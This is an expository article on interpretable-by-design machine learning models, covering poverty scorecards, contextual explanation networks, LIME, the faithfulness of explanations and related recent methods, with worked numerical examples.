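# Models that explain each prediction through interpretable features

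## What does it mean for a model to explain each prediction in terms a person can read?

Some machine learning models give, with each prediction, a short explanation in terms that a person in the field can read. The explanation may be a set of weights on survey answers, a few words picked out of a film review, or a list of named findings in an X-ray image. The model computes the explanation first and then makes its prediction from it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" among the many names for such models. Interest in them grew with deep neural networks, which predict well from images, text and other raw data but whose internal arithmetic nobody can follow by reading it.

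Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, found no agreed definition of interpretability in the field. They cite two working requirements from the researcher Zachary Lipton: a person should be able to take in the model in a limited time, and its inputs and parameters should have an intuitive meaning. A linear model with a handful of terms can meet both requirements, but one with thousands of terms fails the first, however simple each term is.

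### A household and three survey answers

Properly measuring whether a household is poor takes an interview of several hours, so field workers for aid organisations often ask about ten quick questions instead and use a statistical model to estimate the result. Kshirsagar, Wieczorek and colleagues (2017), in *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments*, built such a model for Zambia from a national survey. One question is about the roof: thatch scores 0 points, iron sheets 7, and cement or asbestos 10. The interviewer adds up the points by hand and looks up the probability of poverty in a printed table.

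If the table gives 60 per cent for one household, an explanation would state how much each answer raised or lowered that figure. The thatched roof raised it, crowded sleeping rooms raised it more, and owning chickens lowered it. An interviewer who sees this can notice that someone recorded the roof wrongly and work out how much the error changed the figure.

The Zambian scorecard is a logistic regression with its coefficients rounded to whole points. A smaller one, with three features and invented weights, shows the whole mechanism:

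score = −2.0 + 1.2 × (thatched roof) + 0.5 × (people per sleeping room) − 0.8 × (owns chickens)

probability of being poor = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The yes-or-no features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each feature's contribution is its weight, or coefficient, times its value. The sum below is for a household with a thatched roof, four people to a room and some chickens.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
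|---|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| People per sleeping room | 4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Owns chickens | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| Score | | | 0.4 |

A score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The explanation is exact because the contributions and the constant add up to the score. Replacing the thatch with iron sheets lowers the score by exactly 1.2, to −0.8, and the probability to 0.31. The same change matters far less for a household whose score is 4.0, where the probability drops only from 0.98 to 0.94, because the formula flattens out near 0 and 1. The explanation is exact only about the model, since a new roof would lower the estimate without making the family any richer.

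A second household has an iron roof, two people to a room and chickens, so its contributions are 0, +1.0 and −0.8. Its score is −1.8, which gives it a 0.14 probability of being poor. The weights behind these contributions are the same for every household in the country.

### Context and interpretable features

Using the same weights for every household is convenient as long as each feature means the same thing everywhere, but owning chickens may not. *The DHS Wealth Index* (Rutstein, 2008), a working paper on measuring household wealth from survey data, notes that owning chickens may go with wealth in the countryside and with a lack of it in cities. Suppose the second household lives in a city, where the right weight on chickens is +0.8. Its score becomes −0.2 and its probability of being poor becomes 0.45, compared with 0.14 under the national weights. A separate constant for cities would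 not fix this, because it shifts every urban household's score by the same amount, whether or not the household owns chickens. Estimating the single weight more carefully would not help either, because with both rural and urban households in the data, the estimate tends to fall between the rural and urban values and may be wrong for both.

One fixed set of weights can be wrong, but how often this matters in practice is an empirical question. For their Zambian scorecard, Kshirsagar and colleagues expected trouble finding ten questions that work in both urban and rural areas. They gave each region its own constant but kept one set of weights. On households held out from training, the model still separated poor from non-poor in urban areas, in rural areas and in all ten provinces, though less well in Muchinga than elsewhere. One set of weights may therefore be good enough, and a more elaborate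 model is justified only if it improves on the simpler one.

Where a single model is not good enough, the obvious remedy is a separate model for each kind of place. Rutstein points out that scores from separate urban and rural indexes are not comparable, so a household near the bottom of the urban ranking may be wealthier than one near the top of the rural ranking. Separate models also require somebody to list the kinds of place in advance, which is hard because real settlements change gradually from dense city through suburb and market town to farmland.

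Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, divide the inputs into two parts instead. The interpretable features, which they write *x* and also call attributes, are the quantities that a person can read, such as the survey answers. The context, written *c*, is whatever the model consults to decide which weights to put on those features; it may be raw data such as a satellite image, as in their study of households in Uganda. The score keeps its old form, but its constant and weights now depend on the context:

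score = b(c) + w₁(c) × x₁ + w₂(c) × x₂ + w₃(c) × x₃

For any one household, the explanation is still a short, exact sum over survey answers. A neural network, which can be arbitrarily complex, supplies the numbers b(c) and w(c). A reader can see that chickens counted for +0.8 in this household's case, but the explanation doesn't show why the satellite image led to +0.8.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

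A built-in explanation is one that the model computes and then uses to make its prediction, as in the sum above. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model and plays no part in the prediction.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to that model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of predictions is wrong on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even when an explanation gives the same predictions as the model, it may reach them for different reasons. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the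 risk of rearrest that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

Rudin instead recommends a model simple enough to read. On structured data with meaningful features, this often loses little or no accuracy. Rudin cites a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. Pixels and raw text are harder because a weight on a single pixel means nothing to anyone. Much of the appeal of context-dependent weights is that the network can process the pixels while the explanation uses only the survey answers.

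Post-hoc methods remain popular because they work on models that already exist. The standard example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. LIME first describes the input as a list of recognisable components, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies, perhaps five thousand, by switching off random components, and gets the model's prediction for each. Copies close to the original receive a large proximity weight π and distant copies a small one. Finally, LIME picks a small number of components and explains the prediction by the weights they receive in a linear model g, fitted to the original model f. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, where z is a copy and z′ is the list of ones and zeros showing which components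 are on or off.

The procedure can reveal problems that accuracy alone does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. They also state two limits of their method. The components may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why. The model may also be so nonlinear near the input that no linear model describes it well even there. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling also introduces uncertainty into the result.

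An explanation can also fit a model's decisions closely while relying on worthless features. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images and film reviews, then used LIME to explain them through features corrupted with random noise, which the classifiers had never received. LIME's linear models still reproduced the classifiers' decisions almost perfectly, even when the features were close to pure noise. A contextual explanation network, which had to predict from the same noisy features, lost accuracy as the noise grew. A practical advantage of building the explanation into the model is that worthless features make its predictions visibly worse.

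Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalised this suspicion and proved it in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Someone who knows a model's prediction at one point can already rule out every function that gives a different value there. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining candidates less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity (roughly, the ability of a set of functions to fit random labels). They proved that a gradient, the vector of slopes at a point, is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function with a known slope at one point can still do almost anything a short distance away. They count LIME as an approximate gradient. Gradients become informative if one also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Another remedy is an explanation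 that comes with a guarantee for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

Some versions of this problem also affect built-in explanations. The weights for one household apply only to that household's sum, and the house next door may get quite different weights even if its satellite image is only slightly different.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Rudin holds that interpretable models supply explanations faithful to what they compute. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what determined the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it looks convincing to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two properties. They give a case where this confusion would do harm, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the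 model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome here, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

People cannot detect the problem by inspection because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

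Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to built-in explanations. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, which many language networks use to assign a weight to each word as they process a text. Researchers had treated these weights as ready-made explanations until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them. The check is trivial for the three-feature logistic regression, since the sum is the entire model. It is harder for a model with context-dependent weights, because the network that processes the context could in effect determine the prediction through its choice of weights, so that the survey answers barely affect it.

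Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than treating it as all or nothing, since almost any method fails on some input. Such measures exist, but they rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Forms of built-in explanation

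Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families by the type of explanation they give: feature attributions, transparent functions, named concepts, comparisons with typical examples, or logical rules. Three designs from this scheme are most relevant to readable features.

A network can generate new weights on the features for each input, as in the poverty example with context. It can instead select a few features for each input and predict from those alone. Ji and colleagues class both as attribution methods, the first under local coefficients and the second under subset sampling. When the raw input has no readable features, a concept-based model first predicts some, such as the body parts of an animal in a photograph, and then works out its answer from them.

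## How can a neural network write a small linear model for each input?

Al-Shedivat and colleagues call the neural network that supplies the constant and weights the context encoder. It outputs nothing else, so anything it detects in a satellite image can affect the prediction only by changing these numbers.

### From a context to a set of weights

Call the constant and the weights together θ. A context may leave some doubt about which θ is appropriate, for instance when an image shows the edge of a town. The general model therefore gives every possible θ a probability and averages the resulting predictions:

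P(y | x, c) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

Here P(y | x, θ) is the small readable model, such as the logistic regression for household poverty, and P(θ | c) is the probability that the encoder assigns to θ given the context c. The features x appear only in the readable model, and the context c appears only in the encoder. Someone who knows θ can therefore check a prediction from the survey answers without looking at the image.

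Averaging over many values of θ would give the reader many explanations for each prediction. In their experiments, Al-Shedivat and colleagues use a deterministic encoder, which puts all the probability on a single value, θ = φ(c), where φ is the neural network. The integral then reduces to P(y | x, θ = φ(c)). With two possible answers, this is the ordinary logistic formula with weights that depend on c. With more than two, the model has a set of weights for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. One pass through the network produces both the weights and the prediction, whereas LIME needs thousands of extra evaluations. The readable part can also be a conditional random field, a graphical model of several linked outputs.

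### A dictionary of shared models

An unrestricted encoder could output a new set of weights for every household. A household's single label is not enough to determine its weights, because countless sets would reproduce that label. Yao, Jia, Xing and colleagues note in their review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) that estimating the weights is an ill-posed problem unless something ties the cases together. Al-Shedivat and colleagues add the practical objection that a reader would learn little about the data as a whole from hundreds of unrelated explanations.

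They therefore introduce a dictionary, a small set of K linear models that all inputs share. Each of these models, or atoms, is sparse, meaning that many of its weights are zero. The encoder outputs only K mixing proportions, called attention, which are never negative and add up to one:

θ = α₁(c) θ₁ + α₂(c) θ₂ + … + α_K(c) θ_K

The proportions come from a softmax over K raw outputs of the network. With two atoms, for example, raw outputs of 2.2 and 0 become proportions of 0.9 and 0.1.

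Suppose a dictionary for the household example has one atom for rural areas and one for cities. The rural atom below has the weights from the earlier scorecard, and the urban atom's weights are invented. The satellite image shows dense streets, and the encoder gives the urban atom a coefficient of 0.9.

| | Rural atom | Urban atom | Mixture (0.1 rural, 0.9 urban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
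| Thatched roof | +1.2 | 0 | +0.12 |
| People per sleeping room | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.59 |
| Owns chickens | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.64 |

For a household with an iron roof, two people to a room and some chickens, the contributions are 0, +1.18 and +0.64. The score is −0.18 and the probability of being poor is 0.455. If the image showed farmland and the proportions were reversed, the same survey answers would give a score of −1.62 and a probability of 0.165.

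The example also shows a small drawback of mixing. The urban atom gives the roof no weight, but the mixture does, because every feature in any of the mixed atoms appears in the result. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, 2023) makes the final weights sparse instead. A neural network outputs the weights, and a last layer projects them onto the set of linear models whose absolute weights stay within a limit. For a single household, limiting the sum of the absolute weights to 0.9 would turn 0.12, 0.59 and 0.64 into 0, 0.425 and 0.475. The roof drops out for this household but can return for another, so the context determines which features count as well as how much.

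### Training

Nobody tells the network which images are urban or which atom suits which household. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answers:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ = φ(cᵢ))

Al-Shedivat and colleagues print the equation without the minus sign, so minimising it as written would reward wrong answers. They also penalise the size of the weights. A penalty on absolute values pushes unneeded weights to zero, and a penalty on squares discourages large ones.

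The gradient of this loss shows how the atoms come to specialise. Let p be the predicted probability that a household is poor, and let y be 1 if it is poor and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the weights of atom k is αₖ(p − y)x, so an atom learns mostly from households for which its attention weight αₖ is large. The gradient for the raw output behind αₖ is αₖ(p − y)(sₖ − s), where sₖ is the score that atom k would give alone and s is the score of the mixture. If the city household above is poor, p − y is −0.545. The urban atom alone would have given a score of 0, which is higher than the mixture's −0.18, and the rural atom would have given −1.8. Gradient descent therefore moves attention towards the urban atom, whose prediction was closer to the truth. Over many households, these updates make the atoms specialise in a way that lowers the overall error.

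The size of the dictionary controls how flexible the model is. With one atom, it is an ordinary linear model with fixed weights. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that larger dictionaries brought the validation error down to that of a deep network, and that a small sparsity penalty shrank all but a few atoms to zero.

### Averaging weights or averaging predictions

Weights that depend on context are older than deep learning. In 1993 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models, regressions whose coefficients change smoothly with another variable, such as time. In the classical method, as Yao and colleagues describe it, a statistician finds the coefficients for a new context c\* by fitting a regression in which each training case counts in proportion to the similarity between its context and c\*. This works well when the context is one or two numbers, but it needs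 a measure of similarity, and comparing two satellite images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether the places are alike. A contextual explanation network learns the mapping from context to coefficients directly, so the context can be an image or a text.

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) writes the linear model's weights in both kinds of model as θ = zᵀQ, where z is an encoding of the context and Q is a matrix. In a varying-coefficient model, z is a linear function of the context and Q is the identity matrix, so θ equals z. In a contextual explanation network, z is a deep network's attention and Q contains the dictionary's atoms. The dictionary therefore limits how much the explanations can differ. With 16 atoms, the weights for all inputs lie in a region of at most 15 dimensions, even if the model has 65 features.

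The other close relative is the mixture of experts, which Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991. It can have exactly the same atoms and attention, but it averages the atoms' predictions instead of their weights. Writing σ for the logistic function that turns a score into a probability, the two formulas are:

contextual explanation network: p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂)

mixture of experts: p = α₁σ(s₁) + α₂σ(s₂)

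For the city household, the mixture of experts gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.142 = 0.464, close to 0.455. The gap widens when the atoms have strongly opposing scores. Suppose one atom has attention 0.6 and a score of 2, and another has attention 0.4 and a score of −6. The average score is −1.2, so the contextual explanation network gives a probability of 0.23. The atoms' own probabilities are 0.88 and 0.002, which average to 0.53, so the mixture predicts the opposite label from the same atoms and attention. An extreme score can dominate the average score, but an atom can add no more than its attention to the mixture's probability.

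Both models fit the integral above. A mixture of experts spreads P(θ | c) over K values of θ, while the deterministic encoder concentrates it on one. No single set of weights produces the mixture's prediction, so its explanation is a list of K linear models with a probability for each. If nearly all the attention goes to one expert, the two designs are almost the same. The original mixtures of experts also used the same input to weight the experts and to compute their predictions, and they didn't limit how complex the experts could be.

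When the prediction is a quantity such as income, the choice also changes the shape of the predicted distribution. *CoCoAFusE* (Raffa Ugolini, Tanelli and Breschi, 2025) calls the two options mixing and blending. In one example, two experts predict normal distributions centred on −2 and 3, with proportions of 0.4 and 0.6. Mixing produces a peak near each expert's mean. Blending averages the means and variances, giving a single peak at 1, where the mixture has almost no probability.

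Whether mixing or blending is right depends on the data. Where farmland gradually becomes suburb, intermediate households probably exist, and two peaks would be an artefact. If an image covers a slum next to a walled estate, however, the two peaks are real and the blend describes a household that hardly exists. The model of Raffa Ugolini and colleagues can move between mixing and blending depending on the input. They found that it gave tighter uncertainty ranges than a mixture of experts when one pattern changed smoothly into another, and did as well when the change was abrupt. *Varying-coefficient mixture of experts model for dynamic heterogeneous populations* (2026) combines the two older families in another way, by letting the coefficients of the experts and of the gate that sets their proportions vary with a further variable. The paper uses the model to predict the expression of a gene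 in cells of the developing mouse cortex, with experts that represent hidden cell states.

### Household poverty in Uganda

The Ugandan data come from a 2016 study by Neal Jean and colleagues. Each case is a cluster of households with satellite images and 65 categorical variables from a living standards survey, and the task is to classify the cluster as poor or not poor. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 500 clusters for training and 142 for testing. An image network called VGG-F, already trained to predict how brightly a place is lit at night, turned the images into 4,096 numbers. Because there were so few clusters, the researchers left VGG-F unchanged and trained only a layer of 128 units on top of it, along with the attention and a dictionary of 16 linear models over the survey variables.

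The table gives accuracy and AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen poor cluster above a randomly chosen non-poor one.

| Model | Input | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Ordinary neural network | Both | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5 | 84.2 |

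The images are poor predictors by themselves but seem useful for choosing weights, since both contextual models beat the survey-only regression on both measures. The ordinary neural network received the same information as the contextual models but ranked clusters worse than the survey-only regression. On a small data set, requiring the prediction to come from a linear model may protect against overfitting.

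The contextual explanation network's lead over the mixture of experts is much less secure. The gap is 3.6 percentage points, or five of the 142 clusters. An accuracy of 81.5% on 142 clusters has a standard error of √(0.815 × 0.185 / 142), or about 3.3 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.8 points. Models tested on the same clusters tend to share some mistakes, which would reduce this figure by an amount that depends on the individual predictions.

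It is also unclear how many test cases the table is based on. An accuracy of 81.5% would mean 115.7 correct clusters out of 142, so the figure must be an average over several runs or splits. Al-Shedivat and colleagues say in an appendix that the results come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests each of the 642 clusters once. If so, the standard error of the gap falls to about 2.2 points. The 5.8-point lead over the survey-only regression then becomes fairly convincing, but the lead over the mixture of experts is still within ordinary chance variation, and the mixture of experts has the better AUC. The study therefore supports letting the images influence the weights, but it does not show whether it is better to average weights or predictions.

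Of the dictionary's 16 atoms, the encoder used only two, and it usually gave nearly all its attention to one of them. It tended to pick M1 for clusters that the survey marks as urban and M2 for rural ones. The two atoms put quite different weights on the reliability of the water source and on the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) describes the same two models emerging from a dictionary of 32, but the accuracy figures are also identical, so this may not be independent confirmation. On a map, M1 appears mostly around the major cities and in places that are bright at night. The match with night-time light is less impressive because VGG-F had learned to predict it.

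The network thus nearly learned separate models for urban and rural areas, as a statistician might fit by hand, without receiving the urban or rural label as context. Al-Shedivat and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison, a pair of logistic regressions with one for each value of that label. Without it, readers cannot tell from the table how much the images add beyond the label already in the survey.

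### Film reviews and images

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also tested their networks on three standard classification tasks, whose error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The first task was to decide whether an IMDB film review is favourable. The context encoder processed the full text, and the linear model used either word counts or the proportions of topics found by a separate model. The errors were 5.9% with words and 6.3% with topics. The best earlier result in their comparison was also 5.9%, from a model that used 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews. Their 2018 paper reported higher errors of 6.9% and 7.8%, compared with 13.2% for an ordinary network of the same type as the encoder.

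Producing an explanation did not noticeably reduce accuracy on two image tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error was 0.73% when the linear model used summaries of edge directions and 0.76% when it used pixels, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding errors were 9.2%, 9.6% and 9.4%. A linear model with fixed weights on the same CIFAR-10 pixels had an error of 60.1%, so almost all of the performance must come from the encoder's choice of weights.

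In the dictionary for film reviews, one atom had a positive weight on a topic with the words "kid", "child", "disney" and "family" and a negative weight on a topic about sex and violence. Another atom had the signs reversed. A reader can recognise these as standards for judging family films and films aimed at adults. Topics about bad acting or a great story usually had strong weights of the expected sign, and topics that only named a genre had weights near zero.

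On MNIST, the network usually focused its attention on one atom when it was confident and correct, but spread it over several when it was wrong. Widely spread attention can therefore be a warning that an image is ambiguous or unlike the training data. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained on small fractions of the data, from 1% to 20% of MNIST and from 2% to 40% of the reviews, the contextual networks needed far fewer examples than ordinary ones to come near their full accuracy.

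### Does LIME find the same weights?

A contextual explanation network is an unusual test for LIME because the weights behind each prediction are known. Al-Shedivat and colleagues proved that LIME approximately recovers these weights when applied to such a network.

If LIME's altered copies of an input stay close to the original, their contexts are almost the same and the encoder gives them almost the same weights. The log-odds (the score before the logistic function) are then nearly a fixed linear function of x, and a least-squares fit finds its coefficients. Any error comes from differences between φ(cₖ), the weights for a copy, and φ(c), the weights for the original. If the encoder is Lipschitz with constant L, its weights change by at most L times the change in context. If every altered context also lies within distance r of the original, the error is at most L × r times a factor that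 grows when some feature hardly varies among the copies.

This bound follows from a step in the proof and is more useful than the printed theorem. The theorem bounds the probability that the error exceeds t by a quantity that goes to zero as t grows, but that probability goes to zero for any finite estimate, good or bad.

The theorem also concerns an idealised version of LIME. It assumes two classes, a deterministic encoder and linear explanations, and the proof leaves out LIME's penalty on complexity. This version fits the log-odds, whereas LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it usually fits probabilities. The city household has a probability of 0.455, where the logistic curve has a slope of about 0.25, so fitting probabilities would reduce the weight on chickens from 0.64 to about 0.16. The order of the features would stay the same.

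More importantly, the proof assumes that x and c can change independently. This is reasonable when x is a survey and c is a satellite image. In a film review, however, the words in x come from the same text as c, so deleting a word changes the features and may also change the weights. LIME's coefficient then combines both effects and may not equal the weight the network used. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also point out that agreement is not guaranteed when LIME explains other kinds of models.

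### Noisy and missing features

The experiment with noisy features seems to count clearly against LIME, which still closely matched the original classifier while the contextual explanation network lost accuracy. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found the same contrast when they kept only a random subset of the pixels, edge summaries, words or topics. The network's error rose as the subset shrank, while LIME continued to match the original classifier.

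The results confirm that a close fit is poor evidence for an explanation, but they do not compare the two methods fairly. The classifiers never received the noisy features, so no weights on those features could describe how they worked. The noise could not change the classifiers' accuracy either, so a method that imitates them closely will give flat results as the noise increases. LIME normally derives its components from the model's actual input. The experiment shows the danger of explaining a model through features it never received, a set-up mistake that LIME does not detect.

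LIME can also succeed with noise because it fits a new linear model, with its own constant, around every input. The constant alone can match the classifier's output at that input, whatever the features contain. A stricter test would compare the linear model with the classifier on nearby points left out of the fit.

The same observation applies to the contextual explanation network, whose constant b(c) also changes with every input. In these experiments the encoder received the clean image or text, which was enough to determine the answer. The encoder could in principle have put the answer into the constant, ignored the noisy features and kept the network's accuracy. The rising error shows that these networks did rely on x after training, perhaps because of the small dictionary and the penalties, but the design does not guarantee this. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the features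 are informative only if something else confirms that the network uses them.

### Contextual regression in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has re-examined whether splitting the inputs into context and features helps at all. *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas, 2026) uses pulse oximeters as an example. These devices estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin, and they are less accurate on darker skin because they use the same regression for everyone. Skin shade could be the context that determines which regression applies.

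Suppose a single context variable divides the cases into a few groups, each with its own linear model. Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas proved that a small network of standard parts can represent the combined model exactly over a bounded range of inputs. Their construction starts with the linear model for the group with the lowest context values. Each time the context variable crosses into the next group, a unit switches on and adds the difference between that group's linear model and the previous one.

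In 50 simulations with three groups, this design and ordinary networks had similar median errors at 37 parameters each, but the contextual design had a lower average error because it failed badly less often. An ordinary network with 67 parameters had the lowest error of all, even though the simulated data came from exactly the kind of model that the contextual design represents. The contextual design's advantages are therefore its lower average error at the same size and its readable structure.

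In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) studied how the design of the encoder affects the weights. Their models, which they class as varying-coefficient models, have the same linear form as above. In one experiment, a network used a weighted sum over the pixels to decide whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. When a plain layer of units produced the weights, the network was accurate, but the weights marked the triangles hardly better than chance. The weights did mark the triangles when they were produced by layers that preserve the spatial arrangement of the image. Both networks computed their predictions as exact weighted sums, so this form does not guarantee that the individual terms are meaningful. Showing the network the correct regions for 25 training images, 3% of the total, improved the weights substantially without reducing accuracy.

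Another line of work fits the linear model when a new case arrives, without a trained encoder. Yao and colleagues link the two approaches theoretically. They assume that the weights are a linear function of fixed context features, fitted with squared loss and a penalty on coefficient size. This model is equivalent to a regression on every product of an interpretable feature with a context feature, and a training case influences a prediction to the extent that it resembles the new case in both x and c. Yao and colleagues prove that a simple linear form of the attention used in language models can compute the same type of prediction from examples in its input. The result does not extend to logistic loss or to an encoder that changes during training, so it applies to contextual explanation networks only by analogy.

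*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) turns this idea into a practical method called TICL³. The method uses TabICLv2, a large pretrained network that predicts missing labels in a table from the labelled rows it receives as input. TICL³ first fits one shared linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the training rows. For each new case, it finds the 400 training rows with the most similar representations in TabICLv2 and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows. It then adds the two models' coefficients to get the weights that produce the final prediction for that case.

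Across 386 evaluations on four collections of data sets, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. Its average accuracy was 5 to 9 points above that of logistic regression, depending on the collection. Part of this lead may come from learning from a strong model's predictions, but a comparison on ten data sets isolates the effect of local weights. The shared linear model alone reached 76.1% accuracy, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. Using one fixed set of weights therefore substantially limits accuracy on many ordinary tables, even though it was good enough for the Zambian scorecard.

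Eisenberg and colleagues also compared their explanations with LIME's. TICL³ took about 27 milliseconds to predict and explain a case, whereas explaining the same predictor with LIME took more than 14 seconds. However, LIME applied to TabICLv2 was better at identifying the features that generated each label in four artificial tasks where those features were known, with an average score of 0.71 out of 1 against 0.54 for TICL³. A built-in explanation is guaranteed to report the weights that the model used, but not to find the features that matter in the data.

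Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the report is limited, because changing a feature with a weight of zero can still change the prediction. Such a feature adds nothing to the linear score, but it may have affected which training rows the method retrieved and therefore all the other weights.

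## When do the weights in such an explanation describe how the model behaves?

A weight of +0.64 on owning chickens suggests that a household without chickens would score 0.64 higher if it acquired some. This is correct if the weights are fixed or come from a separate context, such as a satellite image. It can be wrong when a network computes the weights from the same features they multiply, as in many models for tabular data. Changing a feature then changes the weights too, and the explanation doesn't show that change.

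### One prediction, many sets of weights

Suppose a model computes f(x) = x² and presents the result as a weight times a feature, θ(x) × x. The weight must then be θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the explanation reports a weight of 3 and a contribution of 9, and the arithmetic is right. But raising x from 3 to 3.1 raises the prediction from 9 to 9.61, about six times the change in x. The product rule accounts for the difference:

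slope = θ(x) + x × θ′(x) = 3 + 3 × 1 = 6

The reader sees only the first term. The rest is the effect of x on its own weight.

Any function f(x) can be written in this form wherever x is not zero, with f(x)/x as the weight, so the form alone places almost no restriction on the model. With several features, it does not determine the weights either. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the correct prediction is 14, and each set of weights below produces it.

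| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Contributions | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | 3 | 2 + 12 | 4 |
| Everything on x₁ | 7 | 0 | 14 + 0 | 7 |
| Everything on x₂ | 0 | 3.5 | 0 + 14 | 3.5 |

A network can predict x₁ + 3x₂ perfectly while giving x₂ a weight of zero at almost every input, by using (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ as the weight on x₁. A reader would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although it has the larger effect.

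The usual penalty on absolute weights can make this worse. Hammer and colleagues argue that it encourages the network to collapse everything into one weight. Their example needs a small correction, since the penalty is smaller for the true weights than for 7 and 0, and smaller still for 0 and 3.5. For a given prediction, the penalty is smallest when everything rests on the feature with the largest value at that input, which need not be the feature that matters. If the penalty also covers the constant, the constant acts like a feature whose value is always 1. When every feature is smaller than 1, the penalty is then smallest if the whole prediction rests on the constant.

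Nearly the same thing happened when Hammer and colleagues trained an interpretable mesomorphic network, a model that generates a constant and weights from a row of a table and applies them to that same row. The data followed y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. For a test case with x₁ = −0.10 and x₂ = −0.33, the true slopes are 0.67 and 0.90. The network gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009 and put nearly the entire prediction into the constant. A user could not have noticed the problem from the network's accuracy, because its mean squared error over the test set was 0.0115, close to the unavoidable 0.01 from noise. When a different network generated the weights, they were 0.49 and 0.70, so the severity of the problem depends on the design.

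### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed to train the weights to agree with the slopes. Their model first turns the input into a few concepts h(x), each a number that measures how strongly some readable property is present. For a table of data, the concepts can be the features themselves, so that h(x) = x. For an image they might be strokes or textures. A second network supplies a weight for each concept, and an aggregation function g combines the contributions:

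f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

The definition sets five conditions:

- g is additive, so the effect of one contribution does not depend on the others.
- g never falls when a contribution rises.
- The weights change slowly relative to the concepts. Near any input x₀ there is a number L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
- Each concept is interpretable.
- There are few concepts.

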